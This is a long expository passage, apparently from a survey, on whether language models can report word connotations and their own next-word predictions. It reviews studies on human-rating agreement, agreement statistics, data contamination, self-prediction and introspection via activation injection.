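Asking for a free explanation is the most natural test of whether a model will volunteer a connotation, because it gives the model no hint. But a model may discuss physics or legal responsibility without mentioning the tone of "cause", and someone has to decide what a vague reply means. Models also tend to be worse at producing facts about usage than at judging them. In *Integrating AI / LLMs into English-Corpora.org*, Davies summarises seven studies from 2025 that compared GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro with large text collections, and reports that the models were poor at generating words or phrases to fit a pattern but good at classifying ones they were given. The study of phrases, *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs*, found that the models usually ranked phrases well by frequency,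 and even ranked phrases from the collections above their own suggestions. A model might therefore fail to list what people usually "cause" but still recognise that "damage" is more typical than "joy".

Each question, whatever its format, should start a new conversation, because earlier questions and answers can affect later ones. Conde and colleagues suggest that experimenters who put many words into one conversation run the list in two different orders. If the two sets of ratings correlate below 0.96, the answers probably depend on one another.

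### Which answer is correct

If the model replies that "cause" is neutral, an experimenter could check the answer against ratings from people, the words that accompany "cause" in a large collection of text, or the model's own predictions.

Human ratings support the reply. People rated "cause" 5.13 on the 9-point scale. *Using the Anna Karenina Principle to explain why cause favors negative-sentiment complements* (Glass, 2023) cites a second set of ratings in which "cause" scored 5.22, close to the average of 5.38 for all verbs.

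However, "cause" usually appears with words for unpleasant things. Glass searched ten million words of Reddit comments and looked up a pleasantness rating for each verb's direct objects, such as "depression" in "Poverty causes depression". For "cause", 65% of the objects fell below the scale's midpoint of 5, compared with 16% for other verbs. By this standard, "mostly bad" is a better answer than "neutral". The standard still depends partly on human judgement, because people rated the objects. Genre also matters, and linguists disagree about whether "cause" still takes mostly unpleasant objects in scientific writing.

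The third standard is the same model's prediction score. If a model scores 2.48, as in the invented example, an answer that the results people describe with "cause" are neither good nor bad on the whole conflicts with its predictions, but an answer that only calls the word itself neutral may not.

Glass explains the pattern by arguing that people tend to think of good outcomes as needing many conditions at once, and of bad outcomes as needing only one thing to go wrong. For example, if a light needs two switches on, turning either one off is enough to put it out, but turning one on is not enough to light it. When a speaker doesn't know all the circumstances, "x caused y" is safest to say if x was enough by itself, so people can say it truthfully about bad outcomes more often. On this account, "cause" has a neutral meaning, and it appears more with bad events because they are more often the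 kind of event it suits.

Other linguists think the negativity is part of the word's meaning. Glass reports a proposal by Childers that "cause" has an everyday sense that conveys the speaker's negative view and a separate academic sense that does not. The academic sense is meant to account for ordinary questions like "What causes happiness?" If Childers is right, "neutral" is the wrong answer for the everyday sense.

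An experimenter can avoid this dispute by asking the narrower question about usage suggested earlier, but the standard for scoring the answers has to fit the question. Comparing a rating of how pleasant the word itself is with the model's predictions about results would produce a mismatch even if the model had made no mistake.

The word "caused" also changes people's judgements, yet Hauser and Schwarz note that people seldom report such associations when asked what the word means. A model that learned from human text to answer questions exactly as people do would therefore say "neutral" too. So agreement with human raters is a poor measure of whether a model reports its own associations, at least for words like "caused".

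### Agreement with human ratings

Most studies that ask models about words judge the answers against human ratings, and by that standard the models do well. Martínez and colleagues asked GPT-4o how reading each of 13,914 English words makes a person feel, from 1 (very negative) to 9 (very positive), which psychologists call valence. They also asked how calm or excited each word makes a person feel, which is called arousal. They then computed correlations between GPT-4o's answers and three published sets of human ratings (Warriner, Scott and Mohammad). A correlation of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

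| Human ratings | Valence, GPT-4o | Arousal, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Warriner | .90 | .74 |
| Scott | .93 | .56 |
| Mohammad | .87 | .81 |

The sets of human ratings correlate with one another at .86 to .92 for valence and .54 to .68 for arousal. GPT-4o's ratings thus matched each set about as well as the sets match one another. Its weaker results on arousal partly reflect disagreement among people.

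In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) obtained similar figures from a different word list. GPT-4o's ratings of the words correlated with human ratings at .90 for valence and .79 for arousal. The correlations for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust were between .89 and .93. The researchers ran each model twenty times, with some randomness in the replies, to simulate twenty participants. The replies varied less than those of real participants in every comparison, so their spread is a poor guide to how much people disagree about a word.

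In *Affective connotations according to LLMs*, Combs, Dametto and colleagues (2025) tested words more like those that carry social approval and disapproval. They asked GPT-4o, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 to rate words for social identities, behaviours, modifiers and settings in American English, French and German. The models' ratings correlated strongly with those of people from each culture but tended to be too extreme. The models usually did better in English, though this varied with the type of word and the aspect of its meaning.

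A correlation cannot detect that last error. If people rate a word at 3 and a model doubles its distance from the midpoint of 5, the model rates it at 1. If the model did this to every word, the correlation would still be perfect. Martínez and colleagues also found that the spread of GPT-4o's ratings differed considerably from the spread of people's ratings, and they suggest using the rank order of the words instead of the raw numbers for some purposes. An experimenter who wants to know how negatively a model rates "stingy" should compare that rating with the same model's ratings of other words.

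Kriegmair and Wulff tested ten newer models, including Qwen3-235B and gpt-oss-120b, whose average correlations with human ratings ranged from .48 to .67. These averages are not comparable with GPT-4o's .90 for valence alone, because they cover all 14 scales, including humour, the age at which people learn a word, and how strongly people experience it through smell. The questions also gave no examples of extreme words, and the researchers turned off or limited the step-by-step reasoning that several of the models can do before they answer. For every model and every scale, the average of five sampled ratings agreed with human ratings better than the single most probable rating did.

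High correlations on valence are weaker evidence that models can report connotations than they seem. A model could do well on most of the list by knowing what words literally mean and which things people dislike. The examples of very negative words in the GPT-4o questions were "pedophile", "AIDS" and "wreck", which are unpleasant mainly because of what they refer to. Words whose own rating differs from that of the words they usually appear with are too rare to affect the correlation much, since Hauser and Schwarz flagged only about 2.2% of the words they examined. Comparing the ratings of synonyms would be more informative, because a model that rated "thrifty" at 6.5 and "stingy" at 2.5 would be reporting a difference that isn't in their literal meaning.

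### How the question affects the answer

When a model does answer badly, the fault may lie in the question. Hu and Levy examined this with four tasks, which they arranged by how closely they resemble ordinary next-word prediction:

- giving the last word of a sentence
- choosing the likelier of two last words, such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
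- choosing the better of two sentences that differ in grammar

Hu and Levy measured each model's probabilities directly and also asked it for the same judgement in three ways. In the simplest version of the first two tasks, the unfinished sentence came last, so a model could do well by ignoring the question and finishing the sentence. In the most complex version, the sentence came first, followed by the question and then the answer. When they correlated the two kinds of measurement item by item, agreement broadly weakened across both the tasks and the wordings, as mentioned earlier.

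Direct measurement was also nearly always at least as accurate as asking. Every model that performed above chance did better when asked to choose between two sentences than when asked to judge one at a time. Hu and Levy concluded that failing such questions doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge. The six models they tested are old and small by current standards, and none of the questions came with worked examples, which can help models considerably.

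Asking which words usually appear with "cause" is further from next-word prediction than any of these tasks, because the question contains no sentence to complete and the answer must generalise over thousands of sentences. If the trend Hu and Levy found continues that far, models' answers about connotations should agree only weakly with their predictions, but Hu and Levy did not test such questions.

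Presenting a text as something to judge can change a model's predictions about it. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) had a model write short poems about animals, then measured the probabilities it gave to the same words after different requests. In the first experiment, rewording the request to write a poem shifted each word's probability by 0.010 on average, while introducing the poem as one to be rated shifted it by 0.034. The effect was smaller but still clear with a wider range of wordings, and it appeared in all five models tested, both base and chat. It faded over the course of the poem. Part of the difference may be sensible prediction, since the model probably didn't write a poem that a user submits for rating. Either way, answer scores and prediction scores use probabilities from different contexts.

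Hu and Frank (2024) describe the problem in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, using terms from child psychology. Infants of six to nine months can look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Psychologists call an extra requirement like speech a task demand, and distinguish it from difficulty. Using larger numbers makes an arithmetic problem more difficult, while putting it into a story adds demands that have little to do with arithmetic.

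Hu and Frank compared free answers with a choice from fixed options on reasoning problems, and direct questions with probability measurements on word prediction and grammar. In each case they calculated a demand gap, the accuracy with the less demanding method minus the accuracy with the more demanding one. The gap was largest in models with fewer parameters and less training. A small model that calls "cause" neutral may therefore be having trouble with a question that a larger model could handle.

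An experimenter can check for this by asking the same question about words with obvious connotations. If a model can't say that people usually "inflict" bad things, we can learn little from its answer about "cause". If it answers correctly for twenty such verbs and still calls the results of "cause" neutral, the format is a less likely explanation.

Since then, asking has become more accurate than direct measurement for some larger models, at least in grammar. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) tested 67 grammatical constructions with common and rare words. The table gives the percentage of sentence pairs in which each method favoured the grammatical sentence.

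| Model | Base, probability | Base, yes/no | Chat, probability | Chat, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 77.3 | 52.9 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | 78.1 | 73.0 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9 | 79.5 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.9 | 81.7 | 73.9 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 77.4 | 81.1 | 58.9 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.3 | 82.7 | 76.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.6 | 85.9 | 75.2 | 87.2 |

The smallest Gemma model was close to chance on the questions, as Hu and Frank's account would predict. But the three largest models answered better than their sentence probabilities suggested, even before chat training. Differences in scoring explain some of the contrast with Hu and Levy. White and Arase asked about the two sentences separately and gave credit if "yes" was more probable for the grammatical one. Hu and Levy also required "yes" to be more probable than "no" for grammatical sentences and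 less probable than "no" for ungrammatical ones, so a model that tended to say yes to both lost points.

The chat version of Gemma 4 31B shows the opposite problem to the one Hu and Levy described. It scores only 58.9% when judged by sentence probability, so it seems to know little grammar, yet it answers 88.3% of the questions correctly. White and Arase suggest that chat training makes the probability of an isolated sentence depend on other things, such as whether it looks like part of a dialogue. A weak prediction score therefore does not prove that a chat model lacks an association.

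*Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found lower scores for direct probability than for questions in nearly all its comparisons. It tested scalar inference, such as taking "some" to mean "not all". The score was the proportion of items on which a model drew the inference, so a tendency to answer "true" could have raised it. Some questions also have no direct equivalent in the probabilities. In an example from *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025), "he" could refer to either of two men. The probability of "he" is the same in both cases, so the researchers had to ask the models which man it referred to.

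For other properties of language, asking still works badly. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) asked models which words a speaker would emphasise in a sentence. Even with 500 examples, the models did no better than a rule that gives each word its most common label. Their answers contained less information about the context than probes found in model activations, and rewording the question did not close the gap. *To Words and Beyond* (2026) reports that models' ratings of how memorable words and sentences are did not correlate with human data, although training on a few hundred examples generally aligned the ratings with that data.

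One plausible reason for the difference is that people often write about whether things are good or bad, but seldom about which word in a sentence a speaker stressed. Valence may therefore be unusually easy for a model to answer questions about. Most speakers don't notice semantic prosody, so it may be more like emphasis.

### Memorised ratings and usage notes

GPT-4o's correlations may be high because it learned some of the human ratings directly, since they were on the internet before its training. This problem, called data contamination, would raise a model's scores on the rated words without making it any better on others.

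Martínez and colleagues published correlations that allow a partial check for memorisation. They included an earlier system trained on the Warriner ratings. Its arousal ratings correlate with the Warriner set at .92, but with the Scott and Mohammad sets at only .60 and .69. GPT-4o's arousal ratings show no such advantage for Warriner, correlating at .74 with Warriner, .56 with Scott and .81 with Mohammad. The higher correlation with Mohammad could mean that GPT-4o had learned that list or that the list has less random error. The comparison makes heavy memorisation of the Warriner ratings unlikely, but can't rule out some exposure to all three sets.

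Memorisation is a concern with other psychological material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) measured how well models could reproduce published questionnaires on personality and values, and found that larger models in a family generally showed more contamination. This result doesn't apply directly to word ratings, because a short questionnaire that many websites copy is easier to memorise than a table of 13,914 numbers.

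Conde and colleagues recommend several precautions. Researchers can search the training text of the few models whose developers publish it. For other models, they can use methods that detect whether a given string was in the training text, although these sometimes miss text that was there. The best evidence comes from human ratings, collected after the model's training, of words that no published list contains. If the model agrees with people much less on these words than on equally common words from the old lists, memorisation is a likely cause. Researchers can also ask the model for a word's published average rating to two decimal places. If it often gives the exact figures, the table was almost certainly in its training text. A model that can't do this may still have learned the approximate ratings.

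A model's free explanation of a word's connotations may also come from usage guides and linguistics papers. Linguists have used "cause" as an example of semantic prosody since Stubbs described it in 1995, so a model that explains the word's negative associations perfectly may only be repeating what they wrote, much as it could repeat a dictionary's note on "stingy". Asking the model how it reached its answer doesn't help much, as Claude's account of its arithmetic showed.

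Less famous words make a better test. An experimenter could start with Hauser and Schwarz's 307 candidate words, remove any that dictionaries or linguists discuss, and keep those with prediction scores as strong as that of "cause". If the model describes "cause" well and the others badly, it is probably repeating descriptions from its training text. If it describes them all well, that explanation is less likely. No search can cover everything in the training text, though, which is the reason for using invented words.

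## Comparing a model's answers with its own predictions

Suppose a model predicts bad results after "caused" and also answers that people mostly cause bad things. The answer matches the prediction, but a model that answered "bad" for every word would match here too. To learn whether answers generally follow predictions, an experimenter has to score both for many words, compare the scores, and work out how much they would agree even if the answers didn't follow the predictions.

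### Putting both scores in the same form

For two possible next words w₁ and w₂ after a context C, the prediction score is

D = ln P(w₁ | C) − ln P(w₂ | C).

To compare two whole sentences, the experimenter instead subtracts one sentence's log probability from the other's. For "caused", D is 2.48, the difference between the two log ratios in the earlier example.

An answer score does the same with replies, averaged over both orders of the options. In question q₁, option 1 is "bad" and option 2 is "good". In q₂ they change places. The answer score is the average preference for "bad":

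A = ½ { [ln P(1 | q₁) − ln P(2 | q₁)] + [ln P(2 | q₂) − ln P(1 | q₂)] }.

Suppose the preference for "bad" is 2.5 when "bad" is option 1, and −1.5 when it is option 2. The model picks option 1 both times, so its two replies contradict each other. The average is 0.5, which shows a slight preference for "bad" that is much weaker than the preference for option 1.

Such preferences can be extreme. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) tested 19 models by asking which of two sentences follows standard Ukrainian, with each of 1,444 pairs shown in both orders. Ten models chose the same sentence in both orders on fewer than 5% of pairs, whereas random choices would match on about half. A Gemma 3 base model with 12 billion parameters was consistent on 19% of pairs, yet its averaged scores favoured the correct sentence on 84.6%.

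Babarytskyi and colleagues treat that high accuracy as a by-product of the model's preference for one position. However, a constant preference cancels out in the average and would leave accuracy near 50%, so the probabilities must reflect something about the sentences. The replies would still have been nearly useless to a person reading them. A study of what models tell people should therefore report both the averaged score and how often the model chooses the same option when the order is swapped.

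The wording of the question matters too. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* compared three ways of wording its questions and found that the best one varied with the model and the task, so averaging over several wordings is safer than relying on one.

### Agreement beyond chance

Once every item has both scores, the experimenter can calculate their correlation:

r = Σ (Dᵢ − D̄)(Aᵢ − Ā) / √[ Σ (Dᵢ − D̄)² · Σ (Aᵢ − Ā)² ].

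Here D̄ and Ā are the average scores. The correlation is high if words with unusually high prediction scores also have unusually high answer scores. It depends on how strong each preference is, but a constant shift doesn't change it. If a model added 3 to every answer score, it might call every word negative, but r would stay the same.

Cohen's kappa ignores the strength of the preferences and uses only the choices. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, pₑ:

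κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A hypothetical test has 100 pairs of words, and people agree on which word in each pair is more negative. The invented results below show how often the model's predictions and its answers match that judgment.

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Prediction wrong | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The predictions are 80% accurate and the answers are 70% accurate. They agree on 70 of the 100 pairs, 60 where both are right and 10 where both are wrong. If the two were unrelated, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so chance agreement is 62%. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62), or about 0.21. Two accurate measures can agree on most items, but only slightly more often than we would expect from their accuracy alone.

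*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives kappa a more concrete meaning. If two sets of answers are equally accurate, kappa is the share of items on which one set copies the other, assuming the answers to the remaining items are independent. The accuracies in the example differ, so the share differs slightly from kappa. A model that copied its prediction on a quarter of the pairs and answered the rest independently, with an accuracy of two-thirds, would on average produce exactly this table.

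A difference in accuracy also limits how high kappa can be. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), two measures whose accuracies differ by d can't have a kappa above (1 − d)² / (1 + d²). If d is 0.3, this limit is 0.45, but the limit can be much lower when both accuracies are high. With accuracies of 95% and 65%, it is 0.18. If one measure is always right, kappa is zero unless the other is also always right, in which case kappa is undefined. Words like "stingy", which nearly every model gets right both ways, therefore can't be used to measure agreement.

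Kappa is also imprecise in small tests. Klein and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means resampling the existing items many times, with repeats, and recalculating kappa for each sample. With the 100 pairs above, the 95% interval would run from about 0 to about 0.4. Even with 400 items, the interval would be about 0.2 wide.

Equal accuracy doesn't show that the two methods agree, either. Babarytskyi and colleagues compared the methods in the four models whose replies were consistent enough, using McNemar's test, which uses only the items where one method is right and the other wrong. They found no significant difference in accuracy in three of the models. The test also finds no significant difference in the invented example, where those items split 20 to 10, even though kappa is low.

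The fourth model, a Gemma 3 chat model with 4 billion parameters, was right only by probability on 10.4% of pairs and only by answer on 6.9%. Its accuracy was 76.6% by probability and 73.1% by answer, which gives a kappa of about 0.54. The two methods therefore show fair agreement even in the model where their accuracies differed significantly. Some of that agreement may come from differences between types of item. Models usually got the Ukrainian vocative, the form used to address someone by name, wrong by both methods and simpler constructions right by both, so kappa within a single construction could be lower.

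Low agreement may also result from noise. If repeated measurements of the answer score correlate at 0.5, and repeated measurements of the prediction score at 0.8, the two scores can't be expected to correlate above √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63, even if they reflect exactly the same knowledge. An experimenter can estimate this limit by splitting the contexts and the question wordings into halves and comparing the scores from each half.

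High agreement would not prove that answers and predictions come from the same source. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) makes a similar point about the errors of people and image-recognition systems.

### Song and colleagues' test of 21 models

Song and colleagues made the most thorough comparison of this kind. They tested 21 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, OLMo 2 and Mistral families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. In the grammar experiment, they used 1,048 sentence pairs and eight wordings of the question. Five asked the model to choose between the two sentences, and three asked about one sentence at a time. Some wordings asked about English and others asked about the model itself, such as which sentence it was more likely to produce "as a large language model".

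This experiment produced the low kappa of about 0.25 mentioned earlier. Models with fewer than 70 billion parameters were more accurate when the researchers compared probabilities, while models with 70 billion or more were more accurate when the researchers asked them questions. The larger models clearly understood the questions, so confusion about the task can't fully explain the low agreement.

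Song and colleagues then asked whether a model's answers revealed anything specific to that model. They argued that if a model has some access to its own probabilities, its answers should fit those probabilities better than they fit a nearly identical model's. They calculated how well each model's answer scores correlated with its own prediction scores and with those of every other model. Easy items would have hidden any difference, so they kept only the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed.

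On these contested pairs, no correlation exceeded 0.25, even between a model's answers and its own probabilities. Selecting difficult items partly explains these low correlations. Among the OLMo models, the typical correlation was about 0.14 on the contested pairs but 0.36 on the full set.

A model's answers fit the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones, and a model is most similar to itself. Once the researchers controlled for similarity, the advantage of a model's own probabilities disappeared. Its answers fit them slightly worse, by about 0.05, than the trend across other models would predict. This deficit may not mean much, because few other models are as similar to a model as it is to itself, and the trend may flatten at high similarity.

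Some OLMo models differ only in the order of their training data, which makes the comparison cleaner. Using a model's own probabilities instead of another OLMo model's lowered the correlation by 0.01 on the contested pairs and changed it by less than 0.001 on the full set. Neither change was significant.

The second experiment tested something closer to ordinary prediction. Each item was the beginning of a sentence with two possible last words, such as "marriage" and "fielder" after a sentence about Van Gogh "proposing". The items came in four sets of 1,000. One set came from Wikipedia and another from news published after most of the models' training. The other two contained nonsense sentences and random strings of words. Neither ending was correct in these sets, so a model's preferences were less likely to match everyone else's.

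Both methods were almost always right on Wikipedia and news. When asked about the nonsense and random items, the models chose more or less at random. In the OLMo models, the average correlation between one model's answers and another model's probabilities was 0.35 for Wikipedia, 0.40 for news, 0.15 for nonsense and 0.18 for random strings. Using the model's own probabilities raised each figure by less than 0.01. Across all 21 models, the similarity between two models again predicted how well their scores matched, and pairing a model with itself again gave no extra advantage.

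Song and colleagues found the same result when they looked only at models with at least 70 billion parameters. This finding is less certain because none of the large models had a near-identical counterpart.

Neither experiment tested connotations, so the kappa of 0.25 does not estimate how well models report them. Agreement could be higher for connotations, which people discuss more often. An experimenter can use the same method to test them by choosing words on which models disagree and scoring each word from both a model's answers and its predictions. The experimenter can then compare the model's answers with its own predictions and with those of a nearly identical model.

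Such words may be hard to find. Kriegmair and Wulff's models largely agreed about which words are positive, and when two models have the same associations, neither can describe its own better than the other's.

### Models trained to predict themselves

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had already found the advantage that Song and colleagues looked for. They trained models to answer hypothetical questions about their own behaviour. For example, they gave a model the unfinished sentence "Early in 1931, the" and asked what the second character of its response would be, without letting it write the response or reason in text. If the model would continue with "Kingdom of Nejd", the correct answer is "i".

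On kinds of task left out of the training, GPT-4o answered 32.6% of these questions correctly before training and 49.4% after about 30,000 examples. The researchers then trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. Llama predicted GPT-4o's behaviour with 36.6% accuracy, compared with GPT-4o's 49.4% for itself. GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

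In another experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 outputs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training included no questions about how GPT-4o would now behave. Its predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised facts about itself.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, internally working out the response they would give and then reading off its second character. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs. When predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Llama also had no advantage in predicting a more general tendency of its own, whether it would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right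 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

Song and colleagues object that Binder's team didn't control for how similar the models were. Llama and GPT-4o were trained differently, and some things may be easier for one to learn than the other, so each could be better at learning about itself without inspecting anything. Binder's team also tested models trained on thousands of examples of correct self-prediction, while Song's team tested models with no such training, so a model might be able to report on itself but need training to do it.

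Studies published in 2026 disagree in much the same way. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Neither model predicted its own answers better than the other model did with the same training data. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) also found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves, and concluded that a model's general ability mattered at least as much as whether the behaviour was its own. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 read records of other models' past behaviour and predicted what they would do next. Its predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.28, compared with 0.19 for the models' own predictions from the same records.

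By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict that behaviour more than other models' explanations do, even when those models are stronger. Some of the models could draw on their own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models had none and still showed the advantage. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also concludes that leading models have privileged access to their own tendencies, although this ability varied between models and tasks.

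The disagreement is partly about what the outsider is allowed to know. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses a lenient definition of introspection and cites a Gemini model that correctly inferred its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) argues for a stricter definition, under which a model has privileged access only if its report is more reliable than anything a third party could produce with the same or less computation. Another model can also guess the temperature from the style of the same text. In the second paper's tests, models judged their own temperature no more accurately than other models did.

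Under the strict definition, a model is unlikely to have privileged access to the connotations it uses. Anyone who can see its next-word probabilities can find out which words it predicts after "caused" by running it once on the text up to that word. Self-reports would be more useful to people who can only converse with the model.

### Reporting a change inside the model

Comparing two models tests only indirectly whether a report depends on the model's internal state. A more direct test is to change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with several Claude models. Lindsey found the pattern of activations for a word such as "justice" by recording a model's activations when it was asked about justice and subtracting its average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers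 might inject a "thought" into its activations and asked whether it noticed one.

Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. When Lindsey injected the pattern at the most effective point and strength, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, the standard chat models made no false reports in 100 trials. The injections did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they were not simply making the models more likely to agree. In successful trials, the model reported the injection before mentioning the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own words.

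Later work qualified this result. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the detection in large open models but found that the models could often detect that something was unusual without identifying the concept. When they named the wrong concept, they tended to choose a common, concrete one such as "apple". Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found no evidence that eight open models of up to 15 billion parameters could detect changes. Their reports distinguished real changes from sham ones with an area under the curve of 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance. Yet the information was present in the activations of the two models where Ferrara tested probes, which detected the changes with 75% and 95.8% accuracy. A model that Ferrara trained to report the changes succeeded almost perfectly.

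In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) got better results from three small open models by asking a narrower question. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text, or nowhere, and asked the model to say where. The models chose the right place on 44% to 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. They had selected the 300 concepts that worked best in earlier trials and tuned the strength of the injection, so the result shows what the models can do in favourable conditions, not how often they notice changes. They also traced the reports to two groups of components, one that influenced whether the model reported a change and another that helped determine which place it named.

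### Simpler explanations for successful reports

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel tested whether some apparent introspection has a simpler explanation. To count as introspection, a model's report has to meet two conditions. It has to use internal information that nobody could recover from the input alone, and it has to come from a representation of the model's own state rather than directly from that state. They called the second condition second-order computation.

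Singh and colleagues first examined Ji-An and colleagues' method. An experimenter divides sentences into two groups according to the model's activations, shows the model some labelled examples, and asks it to label new sentences. A correct answer seems to require the model to inspect its activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the initial word vectors, which the model had not yet processed in context. The classifiers matched or beat the model, so the model could have succeeded by noticing something about the text instead.

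In another version of the experiment, Ji-An's team had derived the labels from a probe for whether a described action is unethical. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still found a real direction in the activations, but one with no obvious meaning, and the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. This shows that the original success depended on meaning. Models might still be able to report meaningful internal states, since a meaningless direction could be hard to report even for a system with some access to its own states.

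Singh and colleagues also examined a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model predicts how strongly it will hold to a fact when given contradictory evidence. Llama 3 70B scored 46% when predicting the strength of its original belief. A classifier given only the initial vectors of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50%. Singh's team suspects the classifier relied on simple properties such as how common the names are.

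Finally, they added misleading prompts to Lindsey's experiment. In one, they told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not alter its activations directly. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had detected real injections, often reported an injection in response to these prompts too. Even when the models could answer "the text was manipulated" instead, they did not reliably distinguish the prompts from injections. Their earlier success may therefore have come from a general sensitivity to anything unusual.

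Zou and colleagues reply that noticing an internal anomaly can itself count as introspection. Their experiment changed the model's activations but not the input text, which answers the objection that the model located the change using clues in the text. The experiment does not settle whether the model represents its own state, because a simple rule could also turn an unusual activation into the right answer.

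To adapt these controls to connotations, an experimenter could train a classifier on the initial vectors of words like "cause" and "produce" to predict the model's answers. If the classifier predicted them as well as the model's own prediction scores do, the model would need no information beyond those vectors to give its answers. Shuffling the prediction scores among words of similar frequency and pleasantness would show how much of the agreement between scores and answers comes from those properties alone. The experimenter could also state in the prompt that the writer always uses "produce" for disasters, to test whether the model distinguishes ordinary English from the usage described in the prompt.

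### Does labelling sentiment count as introspection?

Singh and colleagues argue that a task can depend on a model's activations without involving introspection. They give the example of sentiment analysis. When a model labels "I hated this film" as negative, it uses its internal representation of the sentence to answer a question about the text, but it isn't reporting on that representation.

Lindsey gives four criteria for introspection. The first three are that a report is accurate, that it depends causally on the state it describes, and that this dependence runs through the model's internal processing, not through text it has already written. A sentiment label can meet all three if it is treated as a report on the model's representation of sentiment. The label is usually right, Tigges and colleagues showed that removing a sentiment direction makes it less accurate, and the model gives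 it without writing anything first. It fails only the fourth criterion, that the report come from a representation of the internal state as such, and Lindsey offers only indirect evidence that Claude meets that criterion.

Binder and colleagues' results also support the distinction. One task their models failed was predicting the sentiment of a review they would write themselves, although models had long been able to label the sentiment of reviews they were given. This gap would be surprising if labelling sentiment were a form of self-knowledge.

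A clearer test would make the model's reading of a text differ from the text itself. Researchers could push a model's activations toward negative sentiment while it reads a neutral sentence. If the model merely labels sentiment, it will call the sentence negative. If it can monitor itself, it might reply that the sentence is neutral but that something is making the sentence seem negative. Lindsey tried something similar by injecting an unrelated word while models read a sentence. The models could often repeat the sentence correctly and name the injected word, but the prompt asked for both.

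Singh and colleagues are therefore right that neither a correct sentiment label nor a correct statement that "stingy" expresses disapproval is evidence of introspection. But this is no objection to Christiano's proposal, because the trainers in his example want to know whether a French speaker sounds angry. A model that used its knowledge of tone to answer, as a sentiment classifier does, would satisfy them even if it couldn't introspect.

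### Which claims need privileged access

The evidence an experimenter needs depends on the claim. The table lists five claims that are easy to confuse.

| Claim | Evidence for it | Does it require privileged access? |
|---|---|---|
| "Stingy" expresses disapproval. | Judgements by fluent speakers | No |
| The results people "cause" are mostly bad. | Counts from a large collection of text | No |
| The model's answers match its predictions. | Agreement between the two scores beyond chance | No |
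| The answers and predictions use the same knowledge. | Changing that knowledge inside the model changes both | No |
| The model knows something about itself that an equally informed outsider can't find out. | Its reports beat those of near twins and outside observers | Yes |

Comparing a model with its near twin tests the last claim, but it can't rule out that a model uses the same knowledge to answer questions and to predict words. If two models have learned the same associations with "cause", and both use them to answer questions, each model's answers will fit the other's predictions as well as its own. Song and colleagues' comparison would then show no advantage for a model's own predictions, even though both models were reporting what Christiano hoped for. Their low kappa is more direct evidence against that kind of reporting, at least for grammar, but noise in the scores could have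 lowered it somewhat.

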